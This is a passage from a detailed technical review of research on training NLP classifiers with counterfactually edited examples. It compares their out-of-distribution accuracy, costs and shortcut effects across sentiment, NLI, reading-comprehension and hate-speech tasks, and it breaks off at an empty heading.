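Tests on other domains address that question and avoid the problem of shared editing habits, because nobody edited the test texts. In the first study, models trained on 1,700 originals and their edits beat models trained on 3,400 originals in 14 of 15 comparisons across five models and three domains. Some gains were large, such as Naive Bayes rising from 66.9% to 82.6% on Amazon reviews.

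Those test sets contained unequal numbers of positive and negative texts, so a model could score higher by giving the more common answer more often. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues repeated the tests with equal numbers. The advantage of the edited data for Naive Bayes on Amazon shrank from 15.7 points to 4.3, which suggests that much of the original gain came from favoring the more common answer. But models still did better with the edited data in all 12 comparisons, by 1.7 to 10.2 points.

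They also tested whether programs could replace the human editors. They used four style transfer systems, which rewrite positive text as negative or vice versa, to produce the second half of the training data. The table gives BERT's accuracy. For style transfer, it shows the best of the four systems on each test.

| Test data | 3,400 originals | 1,700 originals and automatic rewrites | 1,700 originals and human edits |
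|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 80.0% | 78.4% | 83.3% |
| Tweets | 72.6% | 79.3% | 82.8% |
| Yelp | 84.3% | 84.7% | 86.6% |

The human edits did best on all three, and gave BERT 2 to 10 points more than ordinary reviews did. This is the best evidence in the two studies that edited pairs can repair a shortcut, although the gains are much smaller than those on edited test reviews. In the first study, the Bi-LSTM scored 32 points higher on the edited test set when trained with the edits than with extra originals. In the follow-up, no model gained even a third of that in another domain.

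Later machine-written edits have matched or beaten human ones in some tests. *CREST* (2023) reports that human edits improved a different sentiment model on every out-of-distribution dataset tested, but machine-written edits equal to 4% of the IMDb data improved it more. The evidence for edited data is much stronger for sentiment than for NLI, where *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data.

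## The case that edits teach only the features they change

Edited pairs weaken shortcuts because the words an editor leaves unchanged appear under both labels and stop predicting either one. But editors also leave unchanged many words that matter to the label. Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, argue that training on edits can teach a model to ignore those words too.

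In one example, the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. It entails the hypothesis that the two children near the lady "are eating something". An editor can make the hypothesis contradict the premise by changing "eating" to "drinking". Only the verb differs between the two versions, so a Naive Bayes classifier trained on them would give every other word a weight of zero, including "two". It would miss the contradiction in a hypothesis about three children eating. A model trained on ordinary pairs might have learned that numbers matter.

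### A linear model of incomplete edits

Joshi and He work the argument out in a linear model where the label causes the text. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has two robust features, r₁ and r₂, and a spurious feature s. In the original model a feature can consist of several numbers, but one number each is enough to show the effect:

r₁ = m₁y + u₁

r₂ = m₂y + u₂

s = m₃y + u₃

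The m terms are constants, and the u terms are independent random noise with variance 1. In new data, r₁ and r₂ keep their relation to the label, but s may not. The original training data doesn't reveal this difference, because all three features tend to have the same sign as y.

A linear regression that predicts y gives each feature the weight

m / (1 + sum of the squared m's),

where the sum covers the features that correlate with the label. Joshi and He set m₁² + m₂² = 1 and m₃² = 1. The sum over all three features is then 2, so ordinary training gives each feature a third of its m. An ideal model would use only r₁ and r₂. Their squares sum to 1, so each would get half its m, and s would get nothing.

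A complete edit subtracts 2m₁y and 2m₂y from the two robust features, which moves them to where they would typically be under the other label, and leaves s unchanged. In the edited half of the data, s therefore tends to have the wrong sign for the new label. Across both halves, s is uncorrelated with the label, and the regression recovers the ideal weights.

Now suppose the editor changes only r₁. The other robust feature, r₂, stays unchanged, like s, and its correlation with the label also drops to zero. The regression can't distinguish an unedited robust feature from a shortcut, so it gives both a weight of zero and relies entirely on r₁.

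Whether this is better than no editing depends on a = m₁², the share of the robust signal that the edits cover. Joshi and He measure error as the mean squared difference between a model's output and the ideal model's output, on test data where s has no relation to the label. Without edits, the error is 1/6. If the editor changes only r₁, it is

1/2 + a/(1 + a) − 2a/(1 + a) = (1 − a) / (2(1 + a)).

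The first term is the average square of the ideal output, the second is the average square of the model's output, and the third is twice the average of the product of the two outputs. The table shows the calculation for two values of a.

| a | Training data | Weight on r₁ | Weight on r₂ | Weight on s | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Complete edits (ideal) | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | No edits | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.167 |
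| 0.25 | Edits to r₁ only | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.300 |
| 0.8 | Complete edits (ideal) | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | No edits | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.167 |
| 0.8 | Edits to r₁ only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.056 |

The edits nearly double the error when they cover a quarter of the robust signal, and reduce the error by two thirds when they cover four fifths of the signal. The error is the same with and without the edits at a = 0.5.

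According to Joshi and He's Proposition 1, however, incomplete edits do harm whenever a is below about 0.767. The difference comes from a mistake in their proof, where the last term of the error is −a instead of −2a/(1 + a). They treat the average product of r₁ and r₂ as zero. The two features vary independently once the label is fixed, but both tend to share the label's sign, so their product averages m₁m₂. Joshi and He include this average when calculating the first term. At a = 0.6, the proposition implies that these edits do harm, but the error falls from 0.167 to 0.125.

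A separate analysis supports the corrected figure. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, measure the cosine of the angle between a classifier's weights and the ideal weights. With Joshi and He's values, their formulas give a cosine of about 0.71 without edits and √a with edits to r₁ only. These two values are also equal at a = 0.5.

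The slip doesn't affect the main argument. The threshold depends on the strength of the shortcut, so 0.5 doesn't hold in general. If b = m₃², the same calculation shows that edits to r₁ help only when a > 1/(1 + b). For a weak shortcut with b = 0.25, the edits would have to cover more than 80% of the robust signal, because removing the shortcut helps little while losing r₂ does as much harm as before.

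Fan and colleagues think this could explain why edits have worked better for sentiment than for NLI. A review's sentiment depends on relatively few kinds of feature, so edits can cover most of them, whereas NLI labels can depend on numbers, verbs, places and much else. The workers in Kaushik and colleagues' study often edited different parts of the same review, which would cover more features.

### Training on one type of edit

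Nobody can list all the robust features of a text, so Joshi and He used the type of edit as a stand-in for them. They sorted Kaushik and colleagues' NLI edits into six types using grammatical rules. The counts in the table include the seed examples.

| Type | Example | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "A dog is not fetching anything" | 200 |
| Quantifier | "many" becomes "three" | 344 |
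| Word replacement | "swimming" becomes "running" | 1,568 |
| Insertion | "man" becomes "tall man" | 1,462 |
| Deletion | "lazy person" becomes "person" | 562 |
| Phrase replacement | "saw" becomes "had just met" | 2,760 |

Only three of the six edit types had enough examples for training. For each of these, Joshi and He fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 seed examples and 700 edits of that type, then tested it on all six types. They trained the baseline model on 1,400 unedited SNLI pairs. The table shows accuracy averaged over five runs.

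| Training data | Word replacement | Insertion | Phrase replacement | Quantifier | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word replacements | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

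The insertion results look much like the linear model's prediction. Training on insertions raised accuracy by 4 points over the baseline on insertions, but lowered it by 7 points on word replacements and 14 on negation. Training on phrase replacements transferred better, which Joshi and He attribute to the category's breadth. For example, replacing a phrase can include replacing a word.

But some of the apparent harm came from the choice of examples. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different subsets of the data, the baseline model, trained on unedited pairs, had a lower average score on every test. The model trained on word replacements beat it on all five other types, by 1.1 to 3.4 points, and the model trained on phrase replacements beat it on every test. Only the model trained on insertions still did worse than the baseline on most other types, including negation, where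 it scored 57.8% against 66.8%. The negation test has only 80 examples, so a 9-point difference is about seven answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on one type of edit can do harm, but not that it usually does.

Harm was also rarer when edits made up a smaller part of the training data. Joshi and He ran a similar experiment on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, with edits that other researchers had collected. Models trained only on edited examples did no better than guessing, so they mixed 683 edits of one type into a training set of 9,427. The model trained with word replacements beat the unedited baseline on all five types tested, and by almost 10 points on quantifiers. Negation edits lowered accuracy on word and phrase replacements by 2 to 3 points and raised it on the other types. When Joshi and He used 7,000 NLI examples with only 10% edits,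 insertions no longer did any harm, and accuracy on negation was 77.3% with or without them.

The linear model suggests that adding ordinary data protects the features that editors missed, but also makes the edits less effective at removing the shortcut. An unedited robust feature loses all its correlation with the label only when half the examples are edits. If 10% are edits, the feature has its usual relation to the label in 90% of examples and the opposite relation in 10%, so it and the shortcut both keep 80% of their original correlation.

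### More varied edits and more data

If narrow edits are the problem, a wider range should help. Joshi and He tested this by training on insertions and then adding one type of edit at a time, keeping the total at 1,400 examples. Accuracy on MNLI, which none of these models had trained on, rose as they added types. With all the types included, the edited data led to higher accuracy than the same amount of ordinary SNLI data. This supports their argument, but they started with the type that transferred worst and report only one order of adding types, so some of the improvement may have come from using fewer insertions rather than more types of edit.

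Simply collecting more edits did not have the same effect. With fewer than about 2,000 training examples, edited data transferred better to MNLI than the same number of ordinary pairs, but with more examples, ordinary pairs did better. On BoolQ, edited and ordinary data were about equal at 1,000 examples, and adding more edited data worsened performance on another reading test. Joshi and He think this is because additional ordinary examples keep introducing new robust features, while additional edits mostly repeat the kinds of change that editors have already made.

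The benefit also depended on the model. On MNLI, BERT scored 60.2% after training on edited data and 59.7% with ordinary data, a difference within the variation between runs. RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data. Tu and colleagues had found that stronger pretrained models learn more from the few counterexamples already in ordinary data. RoBERTa may therefore have needed the edits less, while still losing robust features they didn't cover. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result gives some reason to doubt that the same edits would help a stronger model more.

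Some later projects tried to make the edits more varied. Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), in *CORE*, search a large collection of unlabeled text for passages related to an example, which a language model then uses to write the edit. They report better transfer than other ways of adding data, for both NLI and sentiment. *NeuroCounterfactuals* drops the requirement that edits be minimal, which improved transfer in sentiment classification. In work on sexism and hate speech, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, found that combining edits tied to the definition of the concept with more general ones reduced unintended bias.

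Broader edits are more likely to change spurious features along with the robust ones, and the original argument for editing depends on leaving spurious features alone. Machine-written edits may also have the wrong label. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, say that language models asked to write an edit in one attempt often fail to change the label reliably. Their method gives the model feedback over several attempts.

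### How edits strengthened the negation shortcut

Edits can also strengthen a shortcut that was already in the data. Most SNLI seed examples whose hypothesis contained "no", "not" or "n't" were contradictions. Joshi and He found that adding the edited examples raised this share, probably because inserting "not" is one of the easiest ways to turn an entailment into a contradiction.

They tested whether this affected models trained on the data. On the negation stress test, where every hypothesis ends with "and false is not true", a model trained on edited data scored 49.6%, against 57.5% for one trained on the same amount of ordinary data. On MNLI pairs that have a negation word in the hypothesis but aren't contradictions, the scores were 55.7% with edited data and 63.3% with ordinary data. The second test uses naturally written sentences, so the problem isn't limited to hypotheses with an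 odd phrase at the end.

The linear model assumes that an editor can change a robust feature without changing a spurious one, but in real text the same word can be both. Adding "not" to a hypothesis reverses its claim, but also gives a model a way to predict contradiction without using the premise. Editors can change meaning only by changing words, so the words they choose can become newly associated with the label. This association would cancel out if editors added "not" equally often to turn contradictions into entailments.

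Word overlap showed a similar pattern. Among pairs where more than 90% of the hypothesis's words were in the premise, the edits raised the share labeled entailment. It is unclear from HANS whether this made models worse, because models trained on edited data and models trained on ordinary data both scored below 10% on the cases where the heuristics fail.

Other studies have confirmed the negation result, including the 2020 study that found no general advantage for edited SNLI data. In *PairCFR*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared models trained on equal amounts of edited and ordinary data, averaging over seven runs. Edited data lowered accuracy on the negation stress test by about 6 points for BERT, 7 for RoBERTa and 10 for SBERT, a smaller model.

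### Using the relation between the two versions

Researchers have also tried to get more out of the same edits by changing how models train on them. Ordinary training shuffles the examples, which discards the pairing between each original and its edit. Before Joshi and He's study, Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020) proposed a way to use this pairing in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*.

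Their method looks at the network's gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the input would change the prediction most. An edit also has a direction, from the numerical representation of the original text to that of the edited one. Gradient supervision adds a penalty for any difference between these directions:

penalty = 1 − cos(gradient, edited − original).

Training then minimizes the usual prediction error plus a multiple of this penalty. Teney and colleagues tested the method on small networks that average word vectors and ignore word order. As a control, they applied the penalty to randomly matched examples. The first three columns of results cover sentiment models, and the last covers NLI models.

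| Training data and method | Amazon | Tweets | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 78.6% | 61.0% | 82.8% | 46.0% |
| Originals and edits | 80.8% | 63.1% | 87.4% | 42.4% |
| With gradient supervision | 81.6% | 65.4% | 88.8% | 46.8% |
| With randomly matched examples | 47.4% | 61.2% | 57.4% | 45.7% |

For sentiment, gradient supervision added 0.8 to 2.3 points to the gain from the edits, while random matching made the Amazon and Yelp results much worse, so the pairing clearly mattered. For NLI, the edits lowered MNLI accuracy by 3.6 points, and gradient supervision raised it by 4.4. But random matching produced 3.3 of those 4.4 points, so most of the improvement didn't depend on knowing which examples belonged together.

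Gradient supervision also doesn't directly address the loss of unedited features. In the linear model, the gradient is the list of weights. If editors change only r₁, the edit points along r₁, and the penalty is smallest when r₂ has no weight. The method encourages the model to rely on whatever the editors changed, so its benefits must come from something other than preserving unedited features, such as weakening a shortcut that ordinary training on the edits had not fully removed.

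Fan and colleagues wanted models to use the features that edits leave unchanged. They first presented their method in *Improving the Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models* (2023) and later extended it. They call the neglect of these features myopia and illustrate it with film reviews. One example is the positive sentence "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". RoBERTa labeled it correctly with 99% confidence after training on original reviews, but labeled it negative by a narrow margin after training on edited ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that minimal edits mostly change opinion words, so the model learns little about words like "but". They hand-picked this example and four similar ones.

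Their method adds two penalties to the usual prediction error. The first treats the original and edited examples as separate datasets and penalizes the model if rescaling its outputs would reduce the error on either. This is meant to favor features that have the same relation to the label in both. The second penalizes differences between the original and the edit in the part of the model's internal representation that has no effect on the predicted label, on the assumption that this part mainly carries spurious features.

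The linear model gives a reason to use both datasets. A classifier trained on original data uses r₁, r₂ and s, while one trained on incomplete edits uses only r₁. At a = 0.5, each has a cosine of 0.71 with the ideal weights. Mixing the two classifiers, with a third of the weight on the original one, raises the cosine to 0.82. The mixture restores part of r₂ but also part of the shortcut.

With human edits, Fan and colleagues report the following average accuracies on data from other sources.

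| Model | Sentiment, edits only | Sentiment, with constraints | NLI, edits only | NLI, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM | 70.6% | 74.3% | 34.7% | 36.2% |
| BERT | 88.4% | 90.1% | 63.5% | 64.7% |
| RoBERTa | 91.6% | 93.0% | 71.0% | 72.7% |

The Bi-LSTM's NLI scores are close to guessing. The largest reported gain was 5.9 points, from 81.6% to 87.5%, for RoBERTa trained on automatically edited reviews. But RoBERTa averaged 90.3% after training on the seed reviews alone, so the constraints recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the edits. The smaller gains are uncertain because the tables give no variation between runs. In the first paper, the baseline for BERT with human edits was 89.0% instead of 88.4%, which made the gain 1.1 points instead of 1.7.

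Qiu and colleagues retested both methods and added a third, contrastive training, which makes the model's representations more alike for examples with the same label and less alike for examples with different labels. An original and its edit differ only in the edited words, but the training also separates the original from other examples with different labels, which differ from it in many ways. Qiu and colleagues argue that this encourages the model to use features that the editors did not change. The table shows their results for NLI, with the two halves of the MNLI test data averaged.

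| Training data and method | BERT, MNLI | BERT, negation test | RoBERTa, MNLI | RoBERTa, negation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 58.4% | 41.0% | 70.8% | 52.5% |
| Ordinary pairs, contrastive | 58.2% | 43.1% | 71.5% | 56.9% |
| Edited pairs | 59.7% | 35.4% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| Edited pairs, gradient supervision | 61.2% | 33.8% | 71.4% | 51.4% |
| Edited pairs, Fan and colleagues' constraints | 60.1% | 42.4% | 70.8% | 51.7% |
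| Edited pairs, contrastive | 61.4% | 39.2% | 72.0% | 55.2% |

In this retest, Fan and colleagues' constraints improved MNLI accuracy by less than half a point over plain training on edits, compared with 1.2 and 1.7 points in their own experiments. The constraints did undo most or all of the harm on the negation test. Gradient supervision helped more on MNLI but slightly lowered BERT's negation score, as one might expect, since it increases reliance on the edited words.

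Contrastive training had the best MNLI scores for both models. The BERT scores come from a version that leaves neutral pairs out of the contrastive part. Including them lowered BERT's accuracy to 60.5% on MNLI and 36.0% on the negation test. Qiu and colleagues think this is because neutral pairs have too little in common. *SALAD* (2025), which combines contrastive training with edits by a language model, also uses only edits between entailment and contradiction. But for RoBERTa, contrastive training on ordinary pairs came within half a point of the best MNLI score and did better on negation, so most of the gain over ordinary training did not require edits. Edits helped BERT more on MNLI, adding about 3 points, but they still lowered its negation score by 4.

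## Whether edited data transfers better than ordinary data

To get a model to work on new data, developers can edit existing examples or collect more. They can compare the two approaches by training on equal numbers of edited and newly collected examples, or by spending the same amount of money on each. These comparisons can give different answers if an edit is cheaper than a new example.

### Sentence pairs in equal numbers

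In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman trained RoBERTa-base on three kinds of NLI data: 8,300 pairs from Kaushik and colleagues' collection, made up of seed examples and their edits; five separate draws of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs; and the 1,700 seed examples alone. They ran each kind of training 20 times with randomly chosen settings and compared the median results. The main test was MNLI, which draws on more kinds of text than SNLI.

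Adding the edits to the seed examples raised accuracy on MNLI, but models trained on edited data did no better there than models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Edits would therefore help someone who has 1,700 examples and can't get more.

Huang and colleagues also ran the six stress tests and a diagnostic set that covers word meaning, sentence structure, logic and world knowledge. Edited and ordinary data led to similar scores on most categories. The exception was the negation test, where models trained on the seeds plus over 6,000 edited examples did worse than those trained on ordinary pairs and worse than those trained on the seeds alone, as one would expect if editors often create contradictions by inserting "not". Accuracy on HANS stayed below 3%, presumably on the half where the heuristics fail, which was too low to distinguish the models.

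To find out why the edits beat the seeds alone, the researchers measured how varied each training set was by counting its distinct words and distinct sequences of two to four words.

| Length of sequence | Seeds alone (1,700 pairs) | Seeds and edits (8,300 pairs) | Ordinary data (8,300 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 3,500 | 4,800 | 6,200 |
| Two words | 13,000 | 21,600 | 30,400 |
| Three words | 19,900 | 36,300 | 52,300 |
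| Four words | 21,500 | 42,500 | 60,200 |

An edited pair keeps one sentence whole and most of the other, so it contains little new text. By these counts, each edited pair added about three four-word sequences that the seeds lacked. An extra ordinary pair would add about six, if a random sample of 1,700 pairs is as varied as the seeds. Huang and colleagues suggest the added variety may be why the edits improved on the seeds. Adding less variety than ordinary pairs could also explain why the edits didn't beat ordinary data, much as Joshi and He argued. The counts only show a correlation, because the researchers didn't compare sets with equal variety.

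Testing on MNLI may also hide some of the benefit. Crowdworkers wrote its hypotheses in much the same way as SNLI's, and words like "not" and "never" predict contradiction in both. A model that keeps this shortcut still gets many MNLI pairs right because of it, so removing the shortcut would improve accuracy little. MNLI accuracy alone therefore can't show that the edits left every shortcut in place. But this doesn't explain the negation result, because that test consists of cases where the shortcut fails, and the edits made performance on it worse.

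### What an edit costs

In *More Bang for Your Buck*, Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) argued that editing an example is usually easier than writing one, so the fair comparison is between datasets that cost the same. Crowdworkers edited yes/no questions from BoolQ to flip their answers, adding or removing at most four terms. "Will there be a season 4 of da vinci's demons?" (no) could become "Was there a season 3 of da vinci's demons?" (yes). The researchers asked for several edits of each question and encouraged workers to continue until a RoBERTa model had low confidence in the right answer. Other workers then answered the new questions, and the researchers dropped any without a consistent majority answer. They ended up with about 17,000 questions based on 4,000 seed questions.

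Suppose a new question costs 1 unit and an edit costs r units. A seed question with c − 1 edits then costs 1 + (c − 1)r, and a budget of b units pays for

number of questions = cb / (1 + (c − 1)r).

The table applies this formula to a budget of 1,500 units, with three edits for each seed.

| Cost of an edit (r) | Seed questions | Edited questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
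| 1 | 375 | 1,125 | 1,500 |
| 0.6 | 536 | 1,607 | 2,143 |
| 1/3 | 750 | 2,250 | 3,000 |

Khashabi and colleagues trained the large version of RoBERTa on datasets like these and averaged the results over five samples. They tested it on 339 BoolQ questions that experts had edited, 260 yes/no questions from another reading dataset called MultiRC, and ordinary BoolQ questions. When an edit cost as much as a new question, the datasets were the same size, and replacing new questions with edits made no difference on two of the three tests. When an edit cost at most 0.6 times as much as a new question, the edited data did better. The paper is inconsistent about the size of this advantage at 0.6. One passage gives 3 to 5 points, and another gives 9 points on the expert edits and 4.5 on MultiRC.

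The edits cost $0.20 each. Khashabi and colleagues didn't know what BoolQ's questions had cost, but thought $0.60 would be typical, which makes the cost ratio r about a third. At that ratio, they estimate an advantage of about 10% on the expert edits and 5% on MultiRC. They conclude from the result for equal numbers of edited and real questions that edits are a good substitute when real questions are scarce, while Huang and colleagues cite the same result as evidence that edits have no advantage of their own.

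The paper's appendix allows another comparison at nearly equal size, between BoolQ's 9,427 training questions and the edited collection's 9,727.

| Training data | MultiRC | Ordinary BoolQ | BoolQ edited by crowdworkers | BoolQ edited by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BoolQ | 70.3% | 86.1% | 68.7% | 71.1% |
| Edited collection | 76.5% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 69.3% |
| Both | 78.8% | 85.5% | 81.1% | 76.4% |

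Here the model trained on edited data scored 6 points higher on MultiRC than the one trained on ordinary data, a difference of 16 questions, but it trailed by more than 6 points on ordinary BoolQ. It did almost 10 points better on the crowdworkers' edits but no better on the experts' edits, so it seems to have learned something about how these workers edit, as well as about reading. Training on both sets did best on three of the four tests and almost as well as ordinary data on the fourth.

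For NLI, editing a sentence may be no faster than writing a new one. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) had professional annotators write 8,500 sentence pairs by each of five methods. In the standard method, an annotator reads a premise and writes one hypothesis for each label in an empty box. In two of the other methods, the annotator instead edited a copy of the premise or a similar sentence already in the box. Annotators took three to four minutes per premise with all five methods, although the researchers had expected editing to save time.

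Editing improved the data in one respect, by greatly weakening the link between negation and contradiction, especially when annotators started from a copy of the premise. No strong new association replaced it. These annotators produced all three labels from the same starting text, whereas Kaushik and colleagues' workers revised examples that already had a label. Bowman and colleagues then trained models on each dataset, fine-tuned them for eight other language tasks, and got the best results with the standard data. This experiment tested transfer to different tasks, not to NLI pairs from elsewhere, but it is another case where data with fewer known shortcuts didn't produce a more useful model.

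Whether edits are worth paying for therefore depends on what they replace. If they take as long as new pairs and transfer no better, Huang and colleagues see no obvious reason to pay crowdworkers for them. In reading comprehension, edits would be worth buying at a third of the price. Comparing equal numbers of edited and ordinary film reviews favors the edits, because reviewers have already published huge numbers of reviews with star ratings. Kaushik and colleagues could have spent the same money on gathering many more ordinary reviews.

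### Sexism and hate speech

Edits have done better against equal numbers of ordinary examples in classifying short social media posts. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) studied sentiment, sexism and hate speech. In one example, an editor makes the sexist post "Females should not commentate on sport" harmless by replacing "Females" with "AI". For sentiment and hate speech, the researchers replaced half of the ordinary training examples with edits. For sexism they replaced a quarter, because workers had edited only sexist posts, turning them into harmless ones.

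The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, over five runs. Logistic regression here is a simple classifier that weights individual words.

| Task and model | Same source, ordinary data | Same source, with edits | Other source, ordinary data | Other source, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sentiment, logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
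| Sexism, BERT | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Sexism, logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Hate speech, BERT | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

The edits improved every score on data from another source but lowered every score on data from the original source. The sentiment gains agree with those that Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues found in other domains. On data from another source, BERT gained only 2 to 3 points for sentiment and hate speech, less than it lost on the original source, so the edits would do more harm than good for anyone whose new data resembles the old. BERT gained 10 points for sexism.

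Sen and colleagues also examined which words the logistic regression models relied on. When the models were trained without edited data, the most important words included "football" for sexism and "script" for sentiment, which reflect the topics of the training data. Training with edited data made gender words more important for sexism and slurs more important for hate speech. The researchers count these as features that belong to the task, but many posts that contain gender words are not sexist.

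In a 2022 follow-up, Sen and colleagues tested what this does to harmless posts. They used posts from the outside datasets that contained gender words or other identity terms, along with the cases in HateCheck. The table gives BERT's error rates.

| Test | Harmless posts flagged, ordinary data | Harmless posts flagged, with edits | Harmful posts missed, ordinary data | Harmful posts missed, with edits |
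|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, posts with gender words | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck cases about women | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Hate speech, posts with identity terms | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Hate speech, all of HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |

For sexism, much of the improvement came from flagging more posts, both harmful and harmless. On the outside posts with gender words, average accuracy over harmful and harmless posts rose from 60% to 65%. On the HateCheck cases about women, it stayed at about 55%, although macro F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.53. Lowering the score at which the model flags a post could produce part of this effect without any edits.

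The edits may be the cause. About 79% of the sexism edits changed a gender word, and many made a post harmless by removing one. The word then appears only in the sexist version, which strengthens its link with sexism, much as happened with "not" and contradiction in NLI. Those harmed would include people who report abuse or describe their own experience of it.

The hate speech results are better. The model trained with edits missed far fewer hateful posts, and on HateCheck it also flagged fewer harmless ones. Sen and colleagues found that it corrected errors on friendly statements such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". They think this is because 55% of the hate speech edits changed words that express emotion, so the model had seen the same group in both hostile and friendly posts.

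These tasks may suit edits better than NLI does because fewer of the shortcuts hold in the outside data. If posts about football happen to be sexist in one collection, more posts from that collection will repeat the pattern, but a collection from elsewhere may not. But SNLI and MNLI share many shortcuts because of how people wrote them. NLI labels also depend on more kinds of features, as Fan and colleagues point out, so edits cover a smaller share of them. None of these studies varied one factor while keeping the others fixed, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

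### Programs that write the edits

The comparison at equal cost would change if a program could write edits for almost nothing. Khashabi and colleagues simulated this case by fixing the number of seed questions at 1,000 and treating edits as free. Accuracy rose with each edit added per seed, up to three. But people had written those edits and checked their answers, whereas a program would have to choose what to change, write the new text and find a way to make sure the label is right.

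*NeuroCounterfactuals* describes one such program for film reviews. The program first finds words for what a sentence is about, such as "movie" or "plot devices", by matching them to a database of concepts. It then generates a new sentence with a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned only on text with the opposite sentiment. As it chooses each word, it favors sentences that contain the chosen concepts, so the result stays on the same subject but can differ a lot in wording. Depending on the variant, the new sentence keeps either the first word of the original or the longest opening that expresses no opinion.

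In the study's controlled comparison, each RoBERTa model trains on 8,173 sentences, with either none or 2,203 of them edited. The table shows average accuracy over 30 runs.

| Source of edits | Tweets | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 77.9% | 94.7% | 90.4% |
| Replacing words with their opposites | 77.6% | 94.2% | 91.0% |
| Removing or replacing words, with a similarity filter | 77.0% | 93.2% | 90.0% |
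| New sentence from the first word | 78.9% | 94.9% | 91.8% |
| New sentence from a neutral opening | 78.7% | 94.8% | 91.9% |
| People | 80.3% | 94.5% | 91.9% |

Edits from the two programs that made small changes beat ordinary data in only one of six comparisons. The freer rewriting beat it in all six, but by at most 1.5 points, and its gains on Yelp were well within the variation between runs. Human edits did clearly better on tweets and about the same elsewhere.

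The program often failed to change the sentiment. In a sample of 50 sentences written from a neutral opening, only about half had the intended label. If that rate held for all 2,203 edits, around 1,100 of the training labels, or 13%, would be wrong. Surprisingly, the data still helped, and checking the labels might have increased the gain. When the researchers increased the number of edits from 4,732 to 7,489, accuracy kept rising on film reviews that experts had edited but leveled off on Amazon reviews.

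Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022) designed a method, *AutoCAD*, that also works for NLI. They first train a classifier on the ordinary data and use its gradients to find the words that affect its prediction most. They blank out those words, and T5, a text generator, fills the gaps to suit a different label. To stop T5 from restoring the original words, they penalize it during training for giving those words a high probability under the wrong label. They then filter out edits that seem to have the wrong label by keeping only the new examples to which the classifier assigns the intended label.

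The penalty and the choice of words both mattered. T5 without training for this purpose produced the intended label 24% of the time, and the full method did so 69% of the time. The next table shows NLI accuracy, averaged over six outside datasets and challenge sets, for models trained on 20,000 SNLI pairs plus the added examples.

| Model | Nothing added | Copies with synonyms | Human edits | AutoCAD edits |
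|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 60.4% | 61.0% | 65.4% | 68.4% |
| BERT, large | 67.4% | 68.2% | 70.0% | 72.2% |
| RoBERTa, base | 72.1% | 70.3% | 73.3% | 73.6% |
| RoBERTa, large | 75.1% | 76.0% | 78.1% | 78.3% |

AutoCAD's edits did best with every model, but the study has no condition with an equal number of fresh SNLI pairs, so it can't show that they beat ordinary data. The copies with synonyms are a weak substitute for that control because they add no new content. The comparison with human edits is also unequal in size, since the program attempted an edit for each of the 20,000 pairs, whereas Kaushik and colleagues' workers had revised fewer than 2,000. The result does show that a larger number of automatic edits can make up for the lack of human care, at least for BERT. For the two RoBERTa models, AutoCAD's lead over the human edits was 0.3 points or less.

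The method is also circular, because the classifier that chooses the words and approves the results learned from the same data as the model it is supposed to improve. If it relies on "not" to recognize contradictions, it will tend to mark "not" as important and approve new contradictions that contain it. Wen and colleagues try to limit this by using only examples that the classifier gets right, but a shortcut gives the right answer on most examples, so many that the classifier gets right for the wrong reason will pass. The words the classifier chose agreed only moderately with those that people had marked as reasons for the label (an F1 score of 0.46). The better scores on outside data suggest that the method can help despite these errors, but on the stress tests RoBERTa-base fell from 67.1% to 65.2%.

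### Wrong labels and missing cases

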